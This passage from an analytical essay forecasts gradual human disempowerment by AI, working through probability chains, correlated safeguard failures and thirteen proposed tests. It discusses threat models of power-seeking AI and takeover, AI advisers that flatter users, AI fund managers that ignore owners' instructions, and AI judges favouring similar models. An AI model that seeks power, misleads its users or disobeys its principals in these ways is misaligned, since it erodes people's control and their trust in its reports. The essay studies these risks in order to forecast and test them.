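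Automation would account for more of the gap than any other premise if the skeptic gave it less than about 32 percent instead of 60, and for more than half of the gap if the skeptic gave it less than about 2 percent. For example, a skeptic might give it 5 percent because some essential work will always need people. The gap would then grow to about 725-fold, and automation would account for 44 percent of it.

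The deadline also affects how much each premise contributes. A skeptic who gives automation a 60 percent chance by 2100 might well give it 5 percent by 2036. The proponent's figure would also be lower for 2036, so a short deadline makes automation the main source of difference between their estimates only if they disagree about how fast it will happen.

A real disagreement over a different AI risk had a similar pattern. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises about AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. The first three were that people could build sufficiently capable systems by 2070 (65 percent), that they would have strong incentives to build them (80 percent), and that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 percent). The other three were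 that some systems would seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent), that this would disempower nearly all humans (40 percent), and that the result would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The product is about 5 percent.

In 2023, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, reviewed the same argument. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises (80, 90 and 58 percent) but lower ones to the last three (25, 5 and 40 percent), and their overall estimate was 1 percent. They differed most from Carlsmith, by a factor of eight, on whether damaging failures would go on to disempower humanity, which they expected people to prevent.

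Forecasters in a group also need to multiply their own figures for the premises before averaging the totals. The invented proponent and skeptic get 20 percent this way, but about 8 percent if they average their figures for each premise and then multiply. Averaging first gives a lower result because it ignores that one of them is pessimistic throughout and the other is optimistic throughout. The superforecasters' group answers to the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the group's overall estimate.

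### Why long chains come out low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. By early 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74 percent, compared with the 25 percent implied by Silver's figures.

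Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case in 2016 to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who break an event into stages underestimate its probability for three reasons. When they estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They are also reluctant to assign extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the overall estimate.

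Forecasters' reluctance to give extreme probabilities can by itself greatly lower an estimate. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent on any stage can't give more than 33 percent to an event that requires five stages, or more than 11 percent to one that requires ten. Anyone who wants gradual disempowerment to look unlikely could split the failure of restraint into three stages, in which companies fail to hold back, states fail to hold back and agreements collapse, then give each a modest probability.

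One famous failure is weak evidence of a general bias, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional all along, and that he had left out other routes because he considered them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called multiplying probabilities a fallacy. Another participant recalled that top forecasters in a large tournament had used the method all the time. Multiplying gives the right answer if the inputs are right, but good inputs are hard to produce.

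Carlsmith acknowledged all three problems and still preferred to give numbers. He pointed out that an argument with very few premises can mislead in the opposite direction, because a single vague premise may hide several conditions that must all be met. To test his estimates, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of what would have to go well.

A skeptic about gradual disempowerment can apply the same test to a 30 percent chance that property fails by 2100. That is roughly equivalent to a 5 percent chance in each decade that property fails for good, or a 95 percent chance that it survives the decade. If the skeptic thinks 95 percent is too high for a decade in which machines take over most work, then 30 percent is too low.

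Forecasters can also estimate the outcome directly and compare the result with the chain's. The superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's chain 1 percent also gave a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these answers imply a risk of at least 2.4 percent. Part of the difference comes from the later deadline, and part may come from routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

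### Routes the chain leaves out

Carlsmith called the product of his probabilities a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

The chain of premises for gradual disempowerment has the same gap. It requires property rights to fail, but people could keep their homes and dividends and still lose all influence, as British monarchs lost their power and kept their palaces. The Sienickis warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying the factors makes the total zero if any one of them is zero, and that this must be justified for the particular pathway. A skeptic certain that property rights would survive would estimate the risk at zero, which is wrong if people can lose their influence while keeping their property.

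The solution is to calculate a separate route in which property holds. The skeptic gives property a 70 percent chance of holding. People with money are harder to ignore, so the skeptic might lower the chance of political failure on this route from 40 to 20 percent and leave the other figures alone. The new route then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.76 percent, which more than doubles the total to 1.4 percent. If the proponent likewise lowers the chance of political failure from 80 to 50 percent, the extra route adds 6 percentage points, for a total of 45 percent.

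The probabilities of the two routes can be added because property rights cannot both fail and hold. If the routes overlapped, adding them would count some futures twice. Listing routes can also exaggerate a risk, just as listing stages can understate it. For example, someone might think of ten more routes and give each 3 percent because a smaller number would seem dismissive. This would add 30 percentage points to the estimate without any new evidence.

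### Safeguards that fail together

The skeptic gives property, AI advice and restraint a 30 percent chance of failing each. If the three are independent, all of them fail 2.7 percent of the time. But suppose the world might have some unfavorable feature that weakens all three. In a quarter of possible worlds each safeguard fails 90 percent of the time, and in the rest each fails 10 percent of the time. Each still fails 30 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all three fail is

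0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18.3 percent.

This is almost seven times the figure for independent safeguards. The forecaster initially sees a 25 percent chance of being in an unfavorable world, which rises to 75 percent after one failure and 96 percent after two. The third safeguard, which looked 70 percent reliable at the start, now has an 87 percent chance of failing. Yudkowsky's complaint that people don't update enough applies to these revisions. A forecaster who adjusts only about halfway, using failure chances of 30, 50 and 58 percent, gets less than 9 percent for all three failing.

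If the skeptic's three figures did not already allow for a shared cause, the correction raises the skeptic's total from 0.65 to 4.4 percent. The gap with the proponent shrinks from sixtyfold to ninefold, or by 47 percent on the logarithmic scale, even though the skeptic still gives each safeguard a 30 percent chance of failing. The table at the start of the section may therefore be misleading, because it attributes 73 percent of the gap to separate disagreements about property, advice and restraint, and much of that could be a single disagreement about whether the three would fail together.

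*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example from technical AI safety. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and having one safeguard is as good as having ten. The paper checks seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions under which such methods might fail, and tentatively concludes that the methods share many of these conditions.

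One of their conditions is that developers are unwilling to pay a "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance from making a system safe. Competition could also weaken several of the safeguards in this dispute. The same pressure might lead a company to choose a cheaper AI adviser over a more honest one, lobby against taxes on its profits, and abandon an agreement to slow down.

Relying on AI could be another shared cause. People might use AI to invest their savings, explain new laws and check that a rival country is keeping a treaty. If a few similar models do all three jobs, the same blind spot could affect all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI writes, defends and tests, cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Models that acted as judges also favored models similar to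 themselves. These errors are much simpler than failing to notice that people are losing influence, so the finding is a reason to expect some correlation but doesn't show how much.

Dung and Mai conclude that a safeguard whose weaknesses differ from those of the others can reduce risk more than a more reliable one that fails when they do. Suppose a country with the three safeguards above can add a fourth. One option fails 30 percent of the time but shares the existing safeguards' common cause of failure, so it would reduce the chance of total failure only from 18 to 16 percent. The other fails half the time, but independently of the others, and would reduce that chance to 9 percent. By this reasoning, a clumsy safeguard that uses no AI, such as hand-counted paper ballots, might be a better addition than another excellent AI auditor.

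### Kulveit's shell game

Kulveit thinks specialists regularly overlook shared causes. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes a shell game in which people keep moving the hard part of the problem to someone else's field. When he says people may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why a state might stop caring about people whose work and taxes it doesn't need, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he says culture may drift away from human interests too, they suggest that markets or governments will correct it.

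Each answer is sensible if the other systems still work. Suppose people lose their property 10 percent of the time while the government answers to them and 60 percent of the time once it doesn't, and that the government stops answering to them 40 percent of the time. People then lose their property 30 percent of the time overall, as the skeptic says. An economist who assumes the government stays responsive would put the risk to property at 10 percent. Multiplying that by the political scientist's 40 percent gives a 4 percent chance that people lose both their property and a responsive government. The correct chance is 40 percent of 60 percent, or 24 percent.

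In this example, if property has already failed, the chance that the government has also stopped answering to people is 24 divided by 30, or 80 percent, which matches the proponent's figure. A skeptic who makes this correction raises their total from 0.65 to 1.3 percent and no longer disagrees with the proponent about politics. The whole disagreement about the two premises is now attributed to property, but only because property comes first in the chain. The shares in the first table therefore depend partly on the order in which a forecaster takes the premises.

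Kulveit adds that shifting the problem from one system to another puts more strain on whichever system is left to keep people in power. A government that now supports a minority of its citizens might have to support nearly all of them, just as it loses its selfish reasons for doing so. He also thinks that AI replacing people is the shared cause, since it weakens people's position in the economy, the state and culture at the same time. If he is right, most of the worlds in which AI does nearly all the work are unfavorable, rather than a quarter of them.

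### Why wouldn't good institutions protect each other?

Davidson accepted one part of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he praised the point that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and will no longer have to once human labor is obsolete. But he expected people who kept their money to keep their influence over culture. Krueger objected that the economy and culture could easily make each other worse instead. He worried most that the idea of handing AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, might prevail in the culture.

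Davidson replied that the paper had left him wondering why the economy, the state and culture would not keep one another working well, since they serve people tolerably well now. For example, people with property would vote to protect it, and a government that answered to them would protect it. He agreed that culture could come to favor handing over power even while people still had money, but he thought ordinary competition would be the cause. He therefore saw this as an argument about pressure to hand over power to misaligned AI, which hardly depends on the three systems undermining one another.

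Davidson also assumes that failures are correlated, though his question sounds like an objection to that idea. Systems that hold each other up stand or fall together. He and Kulveit disagree about how often the systems would fail. The next table varies only the share of worlds that are unfavorable, keeping the failure rates at 90 percent in those worlds and 10 percent in the others. The shares are invented, and the labels only roughly indicate whose argument would support them.

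| Unfavorable worlds | Each safeguard fails | All three fail | All three would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (closer to Davidson) | 14% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 30% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 75% (closer to Kulveit) | 70% | 55% | 34% |

Including the shared cause raises optimists' estimates proportionally the most, almost fourteenfold in the top row compared with 1.6-fold in the bottom row, because pessimists already expect each safeguard to fail. Someone who finds Davidson's question persuasive can reasonably keep a low estimate, but should not reach it by multiplying three small probabilities as if the failures were independent.

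Kulveit has the stronger case that the systems would fail together, since even Davidson argues that they support one another. Neither has much evidence on how often they would fail. Institutions that reinforce each other can recover from a small shock, such as a recession or a bad government, and rich democracies have done so many times. Replacing nearly all human work would be a far larger shock, and it would hit all the institutions at once.

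### What resistance would do to the number

Jedlička's objection that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance affects the same calculation. If losing one safeguard makes people defend the others harder, failures become less correlated, and could even become negatively correlated. Suppose property still fails 30 percent of the time, but the outcry lowers the next safeguard's chance of failing to 20 percent and the last one's to 10 percent. All three would then fail 0.6 percent of the time, less than a quarter of the figure for independent safeguards.

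English history has an example of each possibility. The Luddites, textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanization, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing Riots, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines from 1830 onward, were among the disturbances that preceded the Reform Act of 1832. In the second case, an economic loss helped bring about a political gain, though the act did not give the farm workers the vote.

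Jedlička thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may organize better than those rioters did, because many are highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also argues that the expectation alone of very advanced AI could lead people to redirect the technology before it arrives. He calls this break a "social singularity".

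This is his best answer to Kulveit, because people who act before AI replaces them can still strike, and the state still needs their taxes, whereas people who wait until they have been replaced will have nothing left to withhold. A reader of Kulveit's essay made a similar point more tentatively: people are usually shortsighted, but they sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

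Resistance could also provoke a reaction from people whose pay depends on AI companies. Jedlička expects that they could form a loyal bloc with the companies' owners and defend AI against its opponents. Widespread share ownership might enlarge that bloc, so protecting people's incomes this way could make their influence harder to defend politically. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently.

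If resistance makes half of the unfavorable worlds favorable, their share falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and the chance that all three safeguards fail drops from 18 to 9 percent. But if resistance also backfires and makes one in ten of the other worlds unfavorable, the chance rises back to 15 percent. Jedlička doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed or backfire, so his argument supports a wider range more clearly than a lower number.

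His point about differences between countries lowers the risk estimate more reliably, at least for a global outcome. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. An outcome that covers at least 99 percent of humanity would have to include the European Union, which has more than 5 percent of the world's people. If the three safeguards had an 18 percent chance of failing together in each bloc, and the blocs were independent, the chance of the safeguards failing together in all three blocs would be 0.6 percent.

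The blocs are not independent, though, because they compete with one another and many of their companies and governments may use the same few AI models. If Europe kept people in charge and fell far behind as a result, its governments would listen to Europeans but have little power over the rest of the world.

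## Observations up to 2036 that would favor one side

Forecasters who can't agree on a probability can still agree in advance on which events should change it. The most useful events are those that the two sides predict differently, that happen while people can still act, and that the losing side can't easily explain away.

Few headlines would favor one side clearly and early enough to be useful. Another record on an AI benchmark would do little to favor either side, because most skeptics also expect AI to keep improving. If a rich democracy permanently canceled its elections, that would favor the proponents, but it would come too late to help that country's citizens. Falling trust in government would come early enough, but people have lost trust in governments many times for reasons unrelated to AI.

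### How much an answer is worth

A question's value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. For a yes-or-no question,

value = P(yes) × |estimate if yes − estimate now| + P(no) × |estimate if no − estimate now|.

Suppose someone puts the probability of gradual disempowerment at 10 percent and sees a 20 percent chance that some event will happen by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 30 percent if it happened and lower it to 5 percent if it didn't. The value of the observation is the average size of that change, which is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. The two halves of the sum are always equal, because anyone who expects the observation to raise their estimate on average should already have a higher estimate.

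The value also equals

2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|,

where p is the current estimate, a is the chance of the event if the proponents are right, and b is its chance if the skeptics are right. The value therefore depends on the difference between a and b, while the likelihood ratio is one divided by the other. An event with chances of 3 and 1 percent has a likelihood ratio of three, but it probably won't happen on either view, so at an estimate of 10 percent its value is only 0.36 points. An event with chances of 60 and 40 percent has a ratio of 1.5 and a value of 3.6 points.

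### What earlier studies found

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice looked for valuable questions about AI risk in general. In the first study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

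They point out that if one question could settle much of the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. The groups were also unsure about different things. The worried group cared most about progress on alignment, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects seemed to matter little to either group.

Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The disagreement is about what happens after capable AI arrives, and it is close to the dispute over gradual disempowerment.

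For the second study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated the most promising ones by how much each would change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions resolving by 2030, both groups found one about "administrative disempowerment" the most informative. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of these things in some country:

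- keep at least 1 percent of the population from a substantial part of their money, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5 percent of GDP, for a year or more;
- keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for at least three months;
- restrict access to all or part of the internet for more than 10 percent of people for at least three months;
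- legally bar more than 5 percent of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

McCaslin and colleagues measured value in a way that gives weight to proportional changes. When an estimate moves from p to q, the information gained is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

They averaged this over the two possible answers and divided it by the maximum, which a question would reach if its answer revealed whether extinction will happen. The administrative question scored 3.55 percent of the maximum among superforecasters and 1.26 percent among experts. Most of the superforecasters' figure came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if the event happened, for a score of 25 percent. The other seven had an average score of about 0.5 percent, and three of them would not have changed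 their estimates.

On average, the superforecasters gave the event a 16 percent chance and the experts 37 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 16 people answering *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance at 7.9 percent in early 2025. Manifold's market on the same question stood at 34 percent late that year, but very few people had traded in it. One commenter there objected that most people would expect "administrative disempowerment" to mean something more like AI taking over a national government.

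A more serious problem is that the wording could count events that fall short of disempowerment. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 on suspicion of financial crime. If each account had belonged to a different person, that would have been more than 1 percent of the population, so automated fraud checks might meet the first condition if the freezes lasted long enough. A dictator who used AI to censor the internet could meet the fourth while remaining in charge. The expert who suggested the question also had in mind that the response to the event would be inadequate, but the final wording left this out.

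Two questions closer to gradual disempowerment scored poorly, at 0.26 percent each among superforecasters. One was mainly about whether AI would fill entire executive roles at top companies, and the other was about whether charity, honest government or democracy would decline. The study was about extinction, and these scores might be much higher in a study about a loss of influence that people survive. With so few participants, none of the differences between scores was statistically significant.

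The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a result related to the premise about AI advice. In one round, 58 percent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 37 percent of the public agreed, and 39 percent expected people to get worse at them.

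Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked for forecasts of the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Tests of gradual disempowerment should therefore measure the consequences of AI more than its abilities.

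A poor record of forecasting AI progress is only limited evidence against the skeptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. This weakens the case of skeptics who count on AI improving slowly, but hardly affects the case of those who expect very capable AI and trust institutions to cope with it.

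### Thirteen possible tests

For these tests, the proponents are right if at least 99 percent of people permanently lose their influence by 2100 because AI gradually replaced them.

A test of one premise is weaker evidence about this whole claim than about the premise itself. For example, if the political premise is true, there is a 60 percent chance that responsiveness falls further in countries where wages supply a shrinking share of tax revenue than in other countries. If the premise is false, the chance is 20 percent, so the ratio is three. But skeptics could be wrong about this premise and still be right overall, perhaps because competitors hold back. If the premise is true in half of the futures in which skeptics are right overall, responsiveness would fall further in 40 percent of those futures, and the ratio would be only 60 to 40, or 1.5.

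The probabilities and likelihood ratios in the table are the author's judgments and allow for this. The last two columns show which side each result would favor, and by what ratio.

| Premise | Observation and deadline | Chance if proponents are right | Chance if skeptics are right | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Workers receive less than 50% of US national income in 2035, after economic growth averaging at least 4% a year since 2031 | 50% | 30% | Proponents, 1.7 | Skeptics, 1.4 |
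| Automation | Half the staff of a major port, railway or power company strike for two weeks and output falls by less than 10%, by 2036 | 40% | 20% | Proponents, 2.0 | Skeptics, 1.3 |
| Property | American households outside the richest tenth own at least 20% of the ten most valuable AI companies at the end of 2032 | 20% | 35% | Skeptics, 1.8 | Proponents, 1.2 |
| Property | In an audit by 2032, more than 5 of 100 AI-managed funds and trusts fail to carry out an owner's unprofitable instruction within a month | 40% | 15% | Proponents, 2.7 | Skeptics, 1.4 |
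| Property | One of the 20 largest economies lets AI systems own property with no human beneficiary, by 2036 | 15% | 5% | Proponents, 3.0 | Skeptics, 1.1 |
| Political responsiveness | Popular proposals on AI become American law less than half as often as equally popular proposals on other subjects, by 2034 | 50% | 30% | Proponents, 1.7 | Skeptics, 1.4 |
| Political responsiveness | Responsiveness falls further in countries where wages supply a shrinking share of tax revenue, by 2035 | 60% | 40% | Proponents, 1.5 | Skeptics, 1.5 |
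| Political responsiveness | A country that Freedom House rates as free uses machines, with no officers present, to clear a protest of at least 10,000 people, by 2036 | 30% | 15% | Proponents, 2.0 | Skeptics, 1.2 |
| AI advice | In a year-long trial by 2030, people act on unwelcome AI advice at least half as often as on equally sound welcome advice | 40% | 65% | Skeptics, 1.6 | Proponents, 1.7 |
| AI advice | When AI advice from 2027 about the next five years proves wrong, it was too rosy at least twice as often as too gloomy, by 2032 | 55% | 35% | Proponents, 1.6 | Skeptics, 1.4 |
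| Restraint | The leading AI company keeps to an independently inspected limit for a year and loses at least half its lead as a result, by 2032 | 10% | 30% | Skeptics, 3.0 | Proponents, 1.3 |
| Restraint | The United States and China let inspectors into their data centers to check a written limit on AI, by 2034 | 10% | 20% | Skeptics, 2.0 | Proponents, 1.1 |
| Restraint | Companies that require human approval of major decisions lose at least a quarter of their market share to rivals within five years, by 2034 | 65% | 40% | Proponents, 1.6 | Skeptics, 1.7 |

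The labor share is most informative when the economy is growing fast. If output grew rapidly and workers kept their share of income, the economy would probably still need them. If growth stays below 4 percent, this test favors neither side. That may well happen, since the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of around 4 percent only if AI progress is rapid.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put the American labor share at 57.8 percent of national income in 2030 and 55.7 percent in 2035, with a one-in-four chance that it will be below about 51 percent that year. Employee pay is a smaller share of gross domestic income, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines and buildings, so a drop below half on that measure would not meet the threshold.

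Even a steady labor share would not show that employers need the people they pay. Some forecasters on Metaculus mention "dark leisure", in which employees use AI to finish their work early and spend the rest of the day on something else, while their pay and official hours stay the same. A long strike would show whether an employer still needed them, provided it had not brought in replacement workers or stockpiled goods.

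The first property test requires data that nobody routinely publishes. The Federal Reserve reports how much stock each wealth group owns, but not in which companies, so researchers would have to combine its figures with fund and pension records. Broad ownership would favor the skeptics only modestly, because small shareholders may have no say in what the companies do.

To test effective ownership, auditors could get the owners' permission to tell each AI manager to sell its best investment and give the proceeds to charity. Obeying a profitable instruction would prove little, because a system whose only goal was to grow the fund would also obey it.

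A law letting AI own property for itself has a higher likelihood ratio than the audit, but it is much less likely to appear by 2036, whether proponents or skeptics are right. For someone who starts at 10 percent, the law's value is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the audit.

To measure the lag between public opinion and law, researchers should choose the proposals in advance. They could pick 20 on AI and 20 on other subjects, each with at least 60 percent support in three national polls between 2027 and 2030, and count how many in each group become law within four years. Comparing the groups would account for Congress's usual slowness. But even if far fewer of the AI proposals became law, that would not prove that politicians had stopped needing voters, because companies might lobby harder on AI than on most subjects.

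Government restrictions on AI are a poor substitute for this test. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Neither kind of restriction would show that a state heeds its voters, because both sides would expect a state to act quickly when it sees a threat to its own security.

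The test of automated policing applies only to free countries because skeptics would not be surprised if a dictatorship used machines to clear a protest.

For the first advice test, researchers could give several thousand people an honest AI adviser for a year and record both whether they agree with unwelcome advice and what they do about it. The adviser might tell them, for example, that a planned business will probably fail or that a favorite investment charges too much. If people acted on such advice, that would be only modest evidence for the skeptics, because selling an investment doesn't require the cooperation that saving a country's democracy does.

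The second advice test checks Davidson's hope that AI trained to be truthful where people can check will also be truthful elsewhere. Even an honest adviser's five-year predictions will often be wrong, so counting errors would not be enough. But an honest adviser should be too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic. A sudden recession could make nearly all the advice look too optimistic, so researchers should compare it with predictions made at the same time by AI systems that had no user to please.

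Restraint is convincing evidence only if a company gives up a substantial advantage by it. The test therefore requires the leading company to lose half its lead on an independent measure of capability, and inspectors to confirm that it kept to the limit. A company might also lose its lead because a rival had a better idea, so the inspectors should estimate how much of the loss the limit caused.

Researchers could already start comparing companies that require human approval with companies that don't. The best evidence would come from a region that made approval compulsory while a similar neighbor did not, since companies that choose to require it may differ in other ways. If the companies that required approval kept their customers, competition would look much less dangerous.

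The audit, the trial of unwelcome advice and this comparison have the highest values in the table, at 4.5 points each for someone who starts at 10 percent. Researchers could carry out all three studies without waiting for a treaty, a strike or an economic boom.

### Existing trackers

Most trackers measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that these figures don't show whether that use gives people more power or takes it away. For example, if everyone has AI write their code, they may just be getting more done. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given field.

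Storm's dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects recent news and measures of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society. It is convenient for following the spread of AI, but both sides expect AI to spread, so that alone would not favor either. The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index will have the same weakness unless it also measures whether people can still overrule, replace or do without the AI systems they use.

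Metaculus runs an AI Diffusion Index, which combines 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030. A high reading would make the automation premise more likely but would provide little evidence about the other four. Metaculus also runs a US Democracy Threat Index, which concerns the political premise, but most threats to democracy do not come from AI.

*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an index based on forecasters' estimates of the chances of specific events, such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot. The index rises when those estimates do, so it can register a growing danger before any of the events happen. The forecast for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and later settled at 39 percent.

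The post also warns against comparing those readings with earlier years. The organizers wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked which of the events had happened since 2021. If they chose questions based on people's worries in 2025, earlier years would look safer than they were. For gradual disempowerment, the index would be most useful if someone asked the same questions for many countries and compared more automated countries with less automated ones.

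*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. The measure could help distinguish power concentration, in which a few companies or officials would score very high, from a future in which everyone loses influence.

Metaculus' labor hub is the most useful existing tracker because it publishes dated forecasts of a measure the two sides might disagree about. Its forecasts cover only the United States and mostly concern automation.

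AI may soon make it much easier to find better questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several AI models continually estimate the risk of catastrophes. A similar dashboard could estimate how the result of each test would change the chance of gradual disempowerment, though people would then be relying on AI to assess whether they rely on it too much. It would also require conditional forecasts, which Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists among the remaining challenges, even though AI already equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

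### What several results would add up to

Suppose someone gives gradual disempowerment a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if the proponents are right as it is if the skeptics are right. The odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. Five independent results of this kind would multiply the original odds by 32, giving 32 to 9, or about 78 percent.

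The results would more likely be mixed. Suppose each event has a 60 percent chance if the proponents are right and a 30 percent chance if the skeptics are. Each event that doesn't happen then favors the skeptics by a ratio of 1.75. The estimate rises to about 22 percent if three of the five happen and falls to about 0.7 percent if none do.

The five results would probably not be independent. A burst of AI progress could lower the labor share, weaken strikes and hurt companies that wait for human approval, all within a few years. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a common cause makes all five events happen or fail together, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance that all five happen is then about 13 percent if the proponents are right and 3.2 percent if the skeptics are. The combined ratio is only about four, so the estimate rises to 31 percent, compared with 78 percent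 if the events were fully independent. If the chance of a common cause is one in two, the estimate rises only to 20 percent.

A forecaster should therefore prefer tests whose results are unlikely to share a cause. The trial of unwelcome advice and the inspected limit on a leading company would make a better pair than two measures of automation, even if each automation measure had a higher ratio on its own.

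### Good years and moving goalposts

Rising living standards would be weak evidence against the proponents, who also expect them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the short run "probably looks really good for the average human", as goods and services become better and much cheaper. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts likewise thought rapid progress could prevent over a million deaths from disease and add ten years to life expectancy.

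Duvenaud expects that, at first, politicians who use AI advisers will become more effective and voters will feel better represented. A general rise in political responsiveness by 2030 would therefore favor the skeptics only slightly. A better test is whether the rise lasts in the countries that depend least on people's work and taxes.

Proponents could make their claim impossible to refute by counting both good and bad news as signs of gradual disempowerment. A proponent who isn't reassured by prosperity in 2030 should say in advance what would be reassuring in 2036, such as employers still being unable to withstand a strike.

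Skeptics can also change their argument after seeing the evidence. A skeptic whose case rests on people keeping essential jobs might see the labor share collapse and then say that ownership always mattered more. Skeptics who relied on ownership from the start could fairly say this, but one who relied on jobs should become more worried. Each forecaster should therefore write down in advance which premises they rely on, what result they expect from each test, and which excuses they would accept. A judge trusted by both sides should then assess the results.

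It would help if well-known people on both sides signed such predictions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. A result might therefore persuade more people if it led Davidson or Duvenaud to publicly revise an estimate than if it only appeared in a technical report.

### Waiting for evidence or acting early

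Davidson would postpone most of the response to gradual disempowerment until people understand it better. He considers work on coups and AI takeovers urgent because people might have no time to react once they noticed one. A gradual loss of power would give them time to respond, with help from much better AI. And if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much less effective a response becomes with delay. Suppose a protective measure costs 4 units, and adopting it now would prevent half of a possible loss of 100 units. If the loss has a 10 percent chance, acting now prevents an average loss of 5 units, for a net gain of 1.

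People could instead wait until 2034 for a test that has a 60 percent chance of a worrying result if the danger is real and a 30 percent chance if it isn't, and adopt the measure only after such a result. They would then adopt it 33 percent of the time, at an average cost of 1.3. If the measure still prevented half of the loss, it would prevent an average loss of 3, so waiting would be worth 1.7. If by then it prevented only 30 percent of the loss, waiting would be worth 0.5, and acting now would be better. In this example, waiting is better only if the measure keeps more than about three-quarters of its effectiveness.

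Research that future AI could do better and more cheaply may meet that condition. Measures that people can win only while they are still needed probably don't. For example, voters who want strict limits on automated policing are in a stronger position while the police are still human and the state still depends on voters' taxes. Duvenaud also wants people to improve their forecasting, government and ways of cooperating before they lose their practical power. He admits that this is hard and that hardly anyone opposes better institutions.

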